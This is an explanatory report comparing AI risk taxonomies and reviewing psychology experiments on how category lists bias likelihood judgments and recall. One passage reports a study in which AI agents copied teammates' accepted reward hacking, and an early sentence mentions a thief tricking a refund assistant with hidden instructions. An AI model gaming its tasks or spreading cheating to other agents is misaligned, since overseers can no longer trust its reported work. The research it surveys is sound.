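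If the shop's refund assistant misreads an order and refunds too much, the cause is an AI system acting unintentionally, and the subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness". If a thief tricks it with hidden instructions, the cause is a human acting on purpose, and the subdomain is "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". A pure list of harms, such as Abercrombie and colleagues', would put both under "financial/earnings loss", because the shop loses money either way.

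PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* is for people who assess a single AI system. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are in places such as nuclear plants. The taxonomy groups aspects of the system and its setting into four kinds: what the system can do, what dangerous specialist knowledge it has, how it can act on its surroundings, and which parts of human life or nature it could damage. Assessors trace routes from the first three kinds to the last. For the refund assistant, one route runs from "tool accessibility", because it can issue payments, to "economic & opportunities", because a customer could lose money.

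PRA for AI contrasts this approach with "ad-hoc lists" of risks. But the aspects are also a list that somebody had to draw up, so they have the same weakness as the attributes in a HAZOP. The website also shows only the top three of the design's five levels, and these don't go down to individual hazards.

The last principle is legal duty. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, names four "specified systemic risks" that these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The companies must also search for other systemic risks, but they decide which ones their models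 pose.

### Four cases in six taxonomies

The differences are easier to see with specific cases:

- A criminal generates a video in which a pensioner's grandson appears to ask for money, and the pensioner sends it.
- A lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot for company and withdraws from friends.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that 94 per cent of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.
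- Over ten years, a few companies come to own the AI systems that most other businesses need, and take a growing share of the profits.

In the table, "category" means a heading fits the case, and "forced" means the nearest heading distorts the case or covers only part of it. Some of these placements are debatable.

| Taxonomy | Fraud using generated video | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Cheating that spreads between agents | Gradual concentration of economic power |
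|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Category: fraud, scam and targeted manipulation | Forced: overreliance and unsafe use | None | Forced: disparate access to benefits |
| Shelby and colleagues | Forced: economic loss | Category: diminished health and well-being | None | Category: socio-economic harms |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Category: impersonation/identity theft | Category: addiction | Forced: breach of ethics/values/norms | Category: power concentration |
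| Slattery and colleagues | Category: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Category: overreliance and unsafe use | Category: multi-agent risks | Category: power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| PRA for AI | Category: from multimodal engagement to economic & opportunities | Category: from psychosocial navigation to psychological & cognitive | Forced: autonomy | Category: resource usage & distribution |
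| EU Code (the four named risks) | Forced: harmful manipulation | None | Forced: loss of control | None |

Slattery and colleagues assembled their taxonomy from dozens of others, and it has a category for everything. Cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another is the hardest case to place, because most of these taxonomies describe what a system does to people. PRA for AI comes closer, but it describes one AI entity and its environment. An assessor could treat the other agents as part of the environment and study how readily one agent imitates them, but this would leave out how far the cheating spreads through a network.

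Similar words can also have different meanings in different taxonomies. Weidinger and colleagues are concerned with users who overrate a system because it seems human, but a person can know that a chatbot is a program and still be unable to do without it. Slattery and colleagues kept the phrase "overreliance and unsafe use" and widened the definition to include emotional dependence. Abercrombie and colleagues have a heading that contains the word "cheating", but they mean plagiarism, so a keyword search of their list would find a match unrelated to Vaid's agents.

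Forcing a case into a category can lead people to the wrong remedy. Shelby and colleagues treat economic loss as an allocative harm, and the usual remedy for an unfair lending algorithm is to correct the algorithm. In the pensioner's case, the video generator did what its user asked, so the remedy is more about stopping that user. Under the Code, harmful manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it might cover an industrial-scale fraud campaign but not the deception of a single pensioner.

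Taxonomies also differ in how many headings a case may have. Abercrombie and colleagues allow several, so they can record impersonation for the grandson and financial loss for the pensioner. Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in its most relevant subdomain. If they filed cheating that spreads between agents under "multi-agent risks", their count would not show that the agents were gaming their tasks, and if they filed it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes such gaming, the count would not show the spread. The case also fits "multi-agent risks" only loosely, because the three main ways they describe for groups of agents to fail are miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and an agent that merely copies its neighbour's cheating need not be doing any of these.

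None of the six can record that something happens gradually. Slattery and colleagues' timing category only separates risks before deployment from risks after it, so a fraud that takes an hour and a shift in economic power that takes ten years are classified the same way. However, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), one framework in their collection, Chin (2025), describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including their linearity and reach, and models sudden and gradual loss of control separately.

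Taxonomies of harm cover both harms that HAZOP guidewords could not find in the shop. Abercrombie and colleagues would class the money that customers give up under the voucher policy as a "financial/earnings loss", whether or not anything deviated from the design. Slattery and colleagues list people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency, which is close to the decline in staff skill. A HAZOP team could use headings like these to choose the attributes it applies its guidewords to.

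### How much the frameworks cover

Slattery and colleagues also used their 24 subdomains to measure the coverage of the frameworks they had collected. The March 2026 version of their paper includes 1,725 risks and risk categories from the 74 documents. The median framework included risks from 8 subdomains, and the mean of the scores they list is about 8.4. Coverage ranged from 1 subdomain to 20, with Gipiškis and colleagues covering the most. Two of the documents contained nothing that the team could code. Of the other 72, only 13 covered more than half of the subdomains.

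MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's current home page, gives the number of frameworks as 74. The version history in the December 2025 update adds up to the same total, with 43 original frameworks and later additions of 13, 9 and 9. The same page also says 65 in one place, but that figure matches the previous version and is probably a leftover.

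Coverage varied widely between subdomains. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 per cent of frameworks, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 60 per cent. Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7 per cent (five documents), and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3 per cent (two documents). Both rare subdomains belong to the domain of AI system safety, which appeared in 78 per cent of frameworks, so a summary by domain would have hidden how rarely they appeared. Among the other test cases, power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits appeared in 41 per cent, fraud in 37 per cent and overreliance in 33 per cent.

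A framework can count as covering a subdomain when it discusses only part of it, sometimes a part that the subdomain's name doesn't mention. Shelby and colleagues get credit for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", although fraud fits poorly into their taxonomy. The credit probably comes from their discussion of sexual images made without consent, which the same subdomain includes. Weidinger and colleagues get credit for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", but their own heading concerns people who lack access to AI because of hardware, software or skills. That is unfair distribution, which a framework can discuss without mentioning concentrated power. The share of frameworks that discuss concentrated power may therefore be well below 41 per cent.

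The scores can also be too low. Abercrombie and colleagues get no credit for the privacy subdomain, although "privacy loss" is on their list. Their definition of privacy loss mentions cyberattacks, so the coders may have counted it under security. When each risk can go into only one subdomain, a broad heading that covers several gets credit for only one.

The figures on timing need similar care. Slattery and colleagues placed 62 per cent of the risks after deployment and 13 per cent before it, and the remaining 25 per cent spanned both periods or had no clear timing. They suggest that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats that arise from development, though they accept that nobody knows the right split. Part of the imbalance comes from when a risk is taken to "occur". Developers may introduce a bias when they collect training data, but the bias harms people only after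 a bank starts to use the model. The team coded 61 per cent of the entries on unfair discrimination as post-deployment, even though much of the work to prevent it has to happen earlier.

Governance documents show a somewhat different pattern. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) reports the results of a joint project that used a language model to rate more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and proposals against the MIT subdomains. The documents came from a collection kept by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered subdomains included security, privacy, transparency, and lack of capability or robustness. The five least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization, and environmental harm.

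Multi-agent risks are therefore rare in both risk frameworks and governance documents. Power centralization, by contrast, appears in a fair number of frameworks but is among the least covered risks in governance documents, so a missing category cannot explain the gap. Governments may lack the legal tools to deal with it, or may not want to, and a longer taxonomy would not help much with either problem. The MIT group suggests that coverage may depend on how directly a risk maps onto established regulatory concepts.

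These results describe one collection of documents, mostly proposals from the United States and mainly at federal level. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a snapshot from 23 March 2026 and calls the patterns indicative because systematic validation is still under way. In the pilot for CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing one model to rate more than 950. The model tends to overrate documents that use governance language. It also ranked "governance failure" among the most covered subdomains, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against relying on this result because the model does not interpret the category well enough.

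### A yardstick made from the frameworks it measures

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of everything there is to cover. Slattery and colleagues built theirs from the same frameworks whose coverage they then measured. They started by sorting 100 risks into the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, adding or renaming categories where risks did not fit. They repeated this with another 100 risks, then with the 577 that remained at the time, until every relevant risk had a place. They acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens" for everything that follows.

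The starting point affects the scores. Weidinger and colleagues cover 13 of the 24 subdomains, well above the average, but those 13 descend from their own headings. Slattery and colleagues added the other 11 later, including all six on AI system safety. The score therefore reflects how Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomy more than how thorough Weidinger and colleagues were.

The starting point also affected the size of the categories. Discrimination and toxic content have three subdomains, whereas cyberattacks, every kind of weapon and mass harm share one. The EU Code treats cyber offence as one risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as another. Its four named risks would probably score about 3 out of 24 if coded in the same way. Had the team begun with a taxonomy of catastrophic risks, they might have split weapons into several subdomains and merged the ones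 on discrimination, and the same Code would have scored higher.

A comparison of lists, such as the MIT measure, cannot reveal a gap that all the lists share. For example, FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported on the first version of the repository, which had 23 subdomains but none for multi-agent risks. That version therefore could not have shown that almost everyone was neglecting these risks. The repository can show this now only because a few authors have begun to cover them.

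The repository's history provides some evidence in its favour. Between August 2024 and March 2026, it grew from 43 frameworks to 74 and from about 770 entries to 1,725, yet the team added only one subdomain. The categories evidently describe the literature well, but the literature itself may omit some risks, because the frameworks are not independent of one another. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74, and Abercrombie and colleagues drew on existing taxonomies. A risk missing from the early frameworks could easily be missing from those that built on them.

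Some newer frameworks draw on outside evidence. Li and colleagues (2025) derived theirs from 499 reported incidents, and Stanley and Lettie (2024) used 135 incidents involving chatbots. This makes the frameworks a less circular standard for comparison, although comparing listed risks directly with recorded incidents is a better test.

The figure of 3 per cent also depends on which documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed. They excluded work in languages other than English and, under a rule they added after registering their plan for the review, work on a single category of risk. That rule might well exclude studies that cover only the welfare of AI systems, so the figure may understate how much attention the subject gets. It still fairly describes how rarely broad taxonomies include it.

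A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. With so few documents, reading a few passages differently could easily change the difference between 3 per cent for AI welfare and 7 per cent for multi-agent risks. But both figures are far below the 63 per cent for unfair discrimination, and a few different readings could not explain that gap.

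The Domain Taxonomy also has no "other" category. The Causal Taxonomy has an "other" option for each of its three questions, and the coders used it for between 20 and 30 per cent of risks. About 13 per cent of the extracted entries have no subdomain in the Domain Taxonomy, because they lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. The team had to create proper categories as they built the taxonomy because they had left out "other". A company that uses the finished list has no process for creating new categories and nowhere to record a hazard that does not fit.

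### When a short list is enough

A framework with a low score may not have been meant to cover everything. For example, Tang and colleagues (2024) classify the risks of AI agents that do scientific research, and cover 4 of the 24 subdomains. A laboratory that wants to stop an agent from synthesising a poison does not need a category for job losses.

A narrow framework can also go much deeper. Hammond and colleagues (2025) score 1 out of 24 because they write only about multi-agent risks, yet Slattery and colleagues rely heavily on their work to describe that subdomain. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles share the goal of clearing a path, but together they block traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios. An analyst who works with groups of AI agents would learn more from this framework than from a broad one that gives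 multi-agent risks a single line.

Long lists also have drawbacks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and show due diligence by documenting how they deal with each relevant one. This is sensible for a large AI developer, but the shop would first have to decide whether weapons development and AI welfare are relevant to refunds, and might have less time left for its voucher policy. The MIT taxonomy has no obvious heading for that policy either. "Targeted manipulation" is perhaps the closest, but it belongs to a domain about malicious actors, and the shop's managers are unlikely to see themselves as malicious.

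This defence works only while people use a narrow list for its narrow purpose. It fails if a company uses a list written for language models to review a system that generates video or runs a team of agents. It is also weaker when the purpose is broad, which is the main issue in a dispute over the EU Code.

The AI Act defines systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a large impact, including through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a separate list of risks that companies might consider, and it is not among the four named risks in the final version. Civil-society groups such as CDT Europe, a digital-rights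 organisation, objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. They argued that the Act puts fundamental rights on the same level as safety and that a voluntary code should not rank them lower. They also doubted that companies would investigate risks they were not obliged to.

People who favour the short list can cite the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination usually depends on how somebody uses a model. If an employer uses AI to reject applicants unfairly, other parts of the Act and existing discrimination law apply to that employer, who knows far more about the job and the applicants than the company that trained the model. A short list also lets companies concentrate on risks that could kill many people and that hardly any other law covers.

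The main question is whether a risk to fundamental rights can come from the model itself. In many cases it probably does not. But suppose thousands of employers build their hiring tools on one model that ranks people with certain names slightly lower. Each employer sees only a few odd decisions, which could be chance, while the company that trained the model could find the pattern with a single test. This looks like a systemic risk in the Act's sense, and if it is left to the employers, probably nobody will find it.

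The final Code does not exclude such a case, because companies must still search for systemic risks beyond those it specifies, including risks to fundamental rights. But this search is harder for an outsider to check. A regulator will notice at once if a company's report has no section on cyber offence, which the Code specifies, but cannot tell from a missing section on discrimination in hiring how hard the company looked for that risk.

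## Experiments on how categories change judged likelihood

When a list leaves out a category, the remaining hazards can seem more likely than they are. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with everyday subjects such as cars and the weather.

### A car that will not start

The best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Most had specific causes listed under them, such as lights left on or too little fuel, but a seventh branch, "all other problems", had none.

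*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a task in which students imagined 100 trips that started at least a minute late because the car would not start, and estimated how many of those delays each branch of a fault tree caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities, so students who noticed what was missing should have moved those delays to "all other problems".

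| Delays per 100 | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
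| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", going by the full tree | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The students assigned only a small part of the removed branches' delays to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could still see. The starting, ignition and mischief branches accounted for 39 delays in the full tree, but removing them raised "all other problems" by 6. Removing the battery, fuel and engine branches, which accounted for 53, raised it by 15.

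The group without the starting, ignition and mischief branches answered almost as if those causes did not exist. Dividing all 100 delays among the other four branches in their original proportions gives 43 for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for everything else. The students' actual answers were 43, 31, 12 and 14.

A follow-up study found the same pattern, and people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower overall estimates of how often cars fail to start. The second finding may matter more for hazard analysis, because it suggests that an incomplete list can make a whole system look safer as well as distort comparisons between hazards.

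Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important in total when it was split into two. Adding detail under the existing branches had only small effects, so the number of branches seems to matter more than the amount of detail under them.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also assigned too few delays to "all other problems". Sixteen of them saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and assigned 21.5 delays to that category, but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have received 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing delays to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. These groups were small,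 but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

One of several possible explanations for the students' answers is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who does not see the words "ignition system" may not think of spark plugs.

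Another explanation is ambiguity. The student may think of spark plugs but count them under "other engine problems", the closest heading left. The cause is then still in the analysis, but in the wrong place. Similarly, someone analysing the shop's refund assistant could count a stolen password as a technical error if the form has no heading for fraud.

The last explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and that little is left for "all other problems". This is often sensible, since a form from a real garage would be unlikely to leave out the battery.

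Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They tested credibility by varying how believable the cover story for the tree was. They isolated availability by separately observing which causes people came up with, and measured ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it whenever the designers of a tree could not make the causes and categories clear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although the participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

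The students in the car experiment had a note that the list was incomplete and still ignored most of what was missing, which suggests that a warning won't solve the problem. A note might have corrected them if they gave "all other problems" too little probability because they trusted the list.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. The judged probability of A is then

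P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the "support" for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person under that description. Support has an unusual property. If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A general description has at most as much support as one that names its parts, which in turn has at most as much support as the parts have in total when people assess them separately. Naming a part can remind people of a possibility they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to one they had remembered. The distinction between naming parts and assessing them separately also fits the car experiment, where extra detail under a branch had little effect but splitting the branch had more.

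Suppose that, for the refund assistant, "fraud" and "technical error" each have a support of 3. An analyst will put the chance that a wrongful refund was due to fraud at 3/6, or 50 per cent. If the form instead lists fraud by customers, by outsiders and by staff separately, with supports of 2, 1.5 and 1, fraud has a total support of 4.5. Its judged probability rises to 4.5/7.5, or 60 per cent, and that of technical error falls to 40 per cent, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the assistant.

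Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, cites a 1993 experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital treatment for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason, although "any reason" includes diseases and accidents. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar risk for an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste by going through each improbable way the waste could escape. The audience may leave thinking that they had not realised so much could go wrong. A developer who publishes a long and careful list of AI hazards could leave readers with the same impression.

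Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies rather than probabilities. The shop might therefore get somewhat better answers by asking "how many refunds in a thousand?" instead of "how likely?". But participants in the car experiment estimated delays per 100 and still showed a large effect, so this change would not be enough.

Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability when the named examples are atypical. A taxonomy that illustrates "misuse" only with exotic weapons might therefore make misuse seem less likely, because readers would judge the whole category by those unusual examples.

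### A pull towards equal shares

Support theory depends on the evidence that people can think of. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), offer an explanation that could apply even if people forgot nothing. They suggest that people start by giving every category on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Because the starting point depends on the number of categories, the final judgement does too.

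*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which Clemen published with Ulu in 2008, expresses a similar idea as a weighted average. For a list of n categories, it amounts to

judged probability = (1 − w) × evidence + w × 1/n

where "evidence" is the probability that the person's knowledge supports and w is the weight of the equal split.

Suppose w is 0.4 and the evidence indicates that account theft causes 10 per cent of the assistant's wrongful refunds. On a form with four categories, the analyst's judgement is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 16 per cent. With ten categories, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 per cent, which matches the evidence only because an equal share of ten categories is also 10 per cent. With 24 categories, the number of subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, it is about 7.7 per cent.

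The effect is larger for rare hazards. If the evidence gives one of the four categories only 1 per cent, the analyst will judge it at 10.6 per cent. Account theft is then ten times as likely as that category on the evidence, but the analyst judges it only about one and a half times as likely. A short list can therefore make common and rare hazards seem closer in likelihood than they are, as long as the rare ones have a heading.

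The 0.4 weight is only an illustration, and the real weight probably varies. Suleymanov fitted a related model to data from a coin-flip experiment. With one fixed setting, the model predicted the answers better overall than the assumption that people report their beliefs accurately, but it did worse for some ways of dividing the possibilities. A company therefore could not correct its analysts' estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

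Fox and Clemen found less bias in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. Suleymanov lists other studies that found partition dependence in professional forecasters, lawyers, medical professionals and options traders. The traders' choices were consistent when they knew the probabilities, but depended on the categories when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

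According to Fox and Clemen, availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain partition dependence, but partition dependence cannot fully explain the car experiment either. Suppose students had ignored all their knowledge and split the delays evenly among the branches. In the full tree, "all other problems" and the three branches that a pruned tree leaves out would have received four of the seven shares, or 57 per cent. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" would have received one of four, or 25 per cent. Even these students would have fallen short by only 32 delays. The two groups fell short by 33 and 38, and they clearly did not split the delays evenly, since one of them gave the battery 43 and the engine 12. At least some of the students must have failed to think of the missing causes, or counted them under other branches.

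### What the replication recovered

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording alone can change judged likelihood, even without a list of categories. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities (it will be or it won't). They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. The first wording led to higher estimates, although both describe the same event.

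The five original studies had small samples, from 42 to 144 people each. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. This was a registered report, so reviewers had approved the plan before data collection. Each participant saw either the two-way wording of every question or the wording that suggests a longer list.

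| Question | Equal share, two-way and list wording | Median answer, two-way and list wording | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% and 14% | 24% and 15% | Yes |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a women's lacrosse league of seven teams | 50% and 14% | 20% and 15% | By one of two statistical tests |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% and 3% | 10% and 5% | No |
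| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% and 71% | 60% and 71% | Yes |
| A job applicant gets one of 10 offers among 100 candidates | 50% and 10% | 70% and 50% | Yes |

Five of the seven days are weekdays, so if the explanation is right, the list wording should raise the estimate in the weekday question, and it did. The list wording therefore does not simply make people give lower numbers.

The effects were modest, however. On the Sunday question, Ding and Feldman counted an answer as close to a half or a seventh if it was within five percentage points. Nineteen per cent of people given the two-way wording answered close to a half, compared with 11 per cent of those given the list wording. But 34 per cent of the two-way group answered close to a seventh, so many of them had thought of all seven days without help. Evidence also affected people's answers. Participants in the job study read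 part of a friendly letter of recommendation, and even with the list wording their median answer was five times the equal share.

The largest failure to replicate was in people's decisions. In the original study, people chose between 10 dollars for certain and 50 dollars if one company's shares rose more than those of 29 others. With the two-way wording, 23 per cent took the bet, against 11 per cent with the list wording. In the replication the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the original participants had a chance of winning real money. Still, the replication gives no reason to think that a shift of a few points in an estimate will change people's decisions.

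A more visible split may affect choices more. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) showed people options in a table and paid them according to their choices. Splitting an event in which one option did better raised the share of people who chose that option by about 19.5 percentage points, and further splits added less and less. Guhling and Römeis argue that the position of the new entries also matters. People usually compare hazards in tables too, but seldom with known probabilities.

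Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies supported the original result. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". Both verdicts are defensible, because the plan did not specify how to count a study with three questions and Ding and Feldman decided this only after they had the data. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) explains the decision to recommend the replication and notes that most of the effects were in the same direction as the original ones but smaller.

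### Two dates for a similar milestone

Wording makes an even larger difference in surveys about the future of AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

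An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should come 69 years after the first. Answers to the same two questions were 77 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022, so the gap was not limited to one survey. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the size of the gap is still a good reason not to quote one date without the other.

One possible reason is that, before the question about all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the question about tasks did not, which would be an availability effect. "Task" and "occupation" may also have meant different things to different respondents.

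In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. For the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, but naming a cause may have made it seem more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and most gave round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could shift the median a lot. The means were closer, at about 16 per cent for the broader question and 19 per cent for the narrower one.

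Karger and colleagues, who ran a tournament on existential risks for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how the format of a question affects the public's estimates of such risks. Some people gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage. Others gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events with their probabilities. The median estimates, including those for extinction caused by AI, were a few per cent in the first group and far less than one in a million in the second, so the answers depended mostly on the format.

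### Which results show anchoring

In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues came close to a clean test of anchoring, in which only the value people see first varies. They asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from some 40 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. The group told the lower figure generally gave lower estimates for the other causes.

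The car experiments, support theory's unpacking effects and the two dates for AI milestones don't show anchoring in the strict sense, because nobody saw a number before answering. Partition dependence is a borderline case. Fox and Clemen explain it as people starting from a value and adjusting too little, which is also the standard account of anchoring. But people derive this value from the categories rather than being given it, so a form can have the effect without containing any figures.

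The extinction experiment by Karger and colleagues probably involves anchoring, because its examples of rare events came with probabilities. But people also switched from percentages to odds, which make very small numbers easier to express. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny may write "1 per cent" because smaller percentages look strange. To find out how much the examples contributed, an experimenter would have to keep the odds and change only the examples.

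The form of a question can greatly change people's estimates, even when the question includes no list or example. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people how deadly various illnesses are. People who were asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die typically said 393. Others were told how many people had caught influenza and asked how many of them died, and their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000, compared with a true figure of 1.

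### From judging hazards to finding them

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged the likelihood of possibilities that somebody else had written down, whereas hazard analysts have to think of the possibilities themselves. An equal split cannot remove a hazard they have already written down, so account theft stays on the shop's form whether the team judges it at 16 per cent or at 10. The difference matters later, when the team decides what to work on. If the shop investigates every cause with a share above 12 per cent, it will investigate theft when the form has four categories but not when it has ten.

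Availability is more relevant to finding hazards. Russo and Kolzow observed which causes people came up with, which is much closer to what a HAZOP team does when it looks for the causes of a deviation. Their results suggest that when a heading is missing, people think of fewer causes and also give a lower estimate for "all other problems". This fits the experience of Taylor and colleagues with the distillation unit, where the team had a blank space for other causes but did not identify the valve that was still open from an earlier step.

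The number someone assigns to "all other problems" doesn't reliably show which causes they have thought of. A student who gives it 14 delays may have thought of spark plugs and decided that they seldom fail. An analyst who sensibly reserves 40 per cent for causes not on the list is less overconfident than the student, but may have no idea what any of those causes are and so be no closer to a safeguard.

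The working conditions also differ. Answers in the car experiment had to add up to 100, so any delays that students did not assign to "all other problems" went to another branch. Ratings in a hazard analysis usually don't have to add up to a fixed total, which may weaken the tendency towards equal shares, though Fox and Rottenstreich found that tendency with questions about single events too. A HAZOP team also has hours to work, drawings to consult and several people's knowledge to draw on. But a new AI system is much less familiar than a car, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that categories have more influence when people know less.

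To measure how lists affect what people find, researchers have to let people name the causes or hazards themselves, as they do when comparing open survey questions with closed ones.

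## Experiments on how lists change what people recall and detect

Survey researchers compare open and closed questions by randomly assigning people to answer in their own words or choose from a list. In an experiment published in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked about 350 Americans to name the country's most important problem. The list deliberately offered four problems that people rarely mention: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. About 2 per cent of the people without the list named one of the four, compared with 60 per cent of those with it, even though the question invited people with the list to name a different problem if they preferred.

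Schuman and Scott found a similar gap when they asked about the most important event or change of the past 50 years. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment on what people want from a job, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes one on the issue that decided people's votes in the 2008 presidential election.

| Question | Answer | Chose it from a list | Volunteered it |
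|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | Any of the four rare problems | 60% | 2% |
| Most important event or change | Invention of the computer | 30% | 1% |
| Most important thing in a job | Chances for advancement | 17% | 2% |
| Most important thing in a job | Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59% | 21% |
| Issue that decided a vote in 2008 | The economy | 58% | 35% |

Listing an answer did not always make it more popular. In the job experiment, high income and job security got almost the same share with and without the list. But people who saw the list rarely gave answers that were not on it. Almost 60 per cent of the open answers about jobs fell outside the five listed options, often because people wanted pleasant work or good conditions, yet only 1 per cent of people with the list gave an answer of their own. In the election survey, the figures were 43 and 8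 per cent. Even after the researchers used the open answers to revise the job list, it covered only 58 per cent of the answers people volunteered.

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, concludes that people generally ignore the chance to volunteer an answer, even if the best one is missing from the list. People may therefore rarely use a blank row marked "other" on the shop's hazard form.

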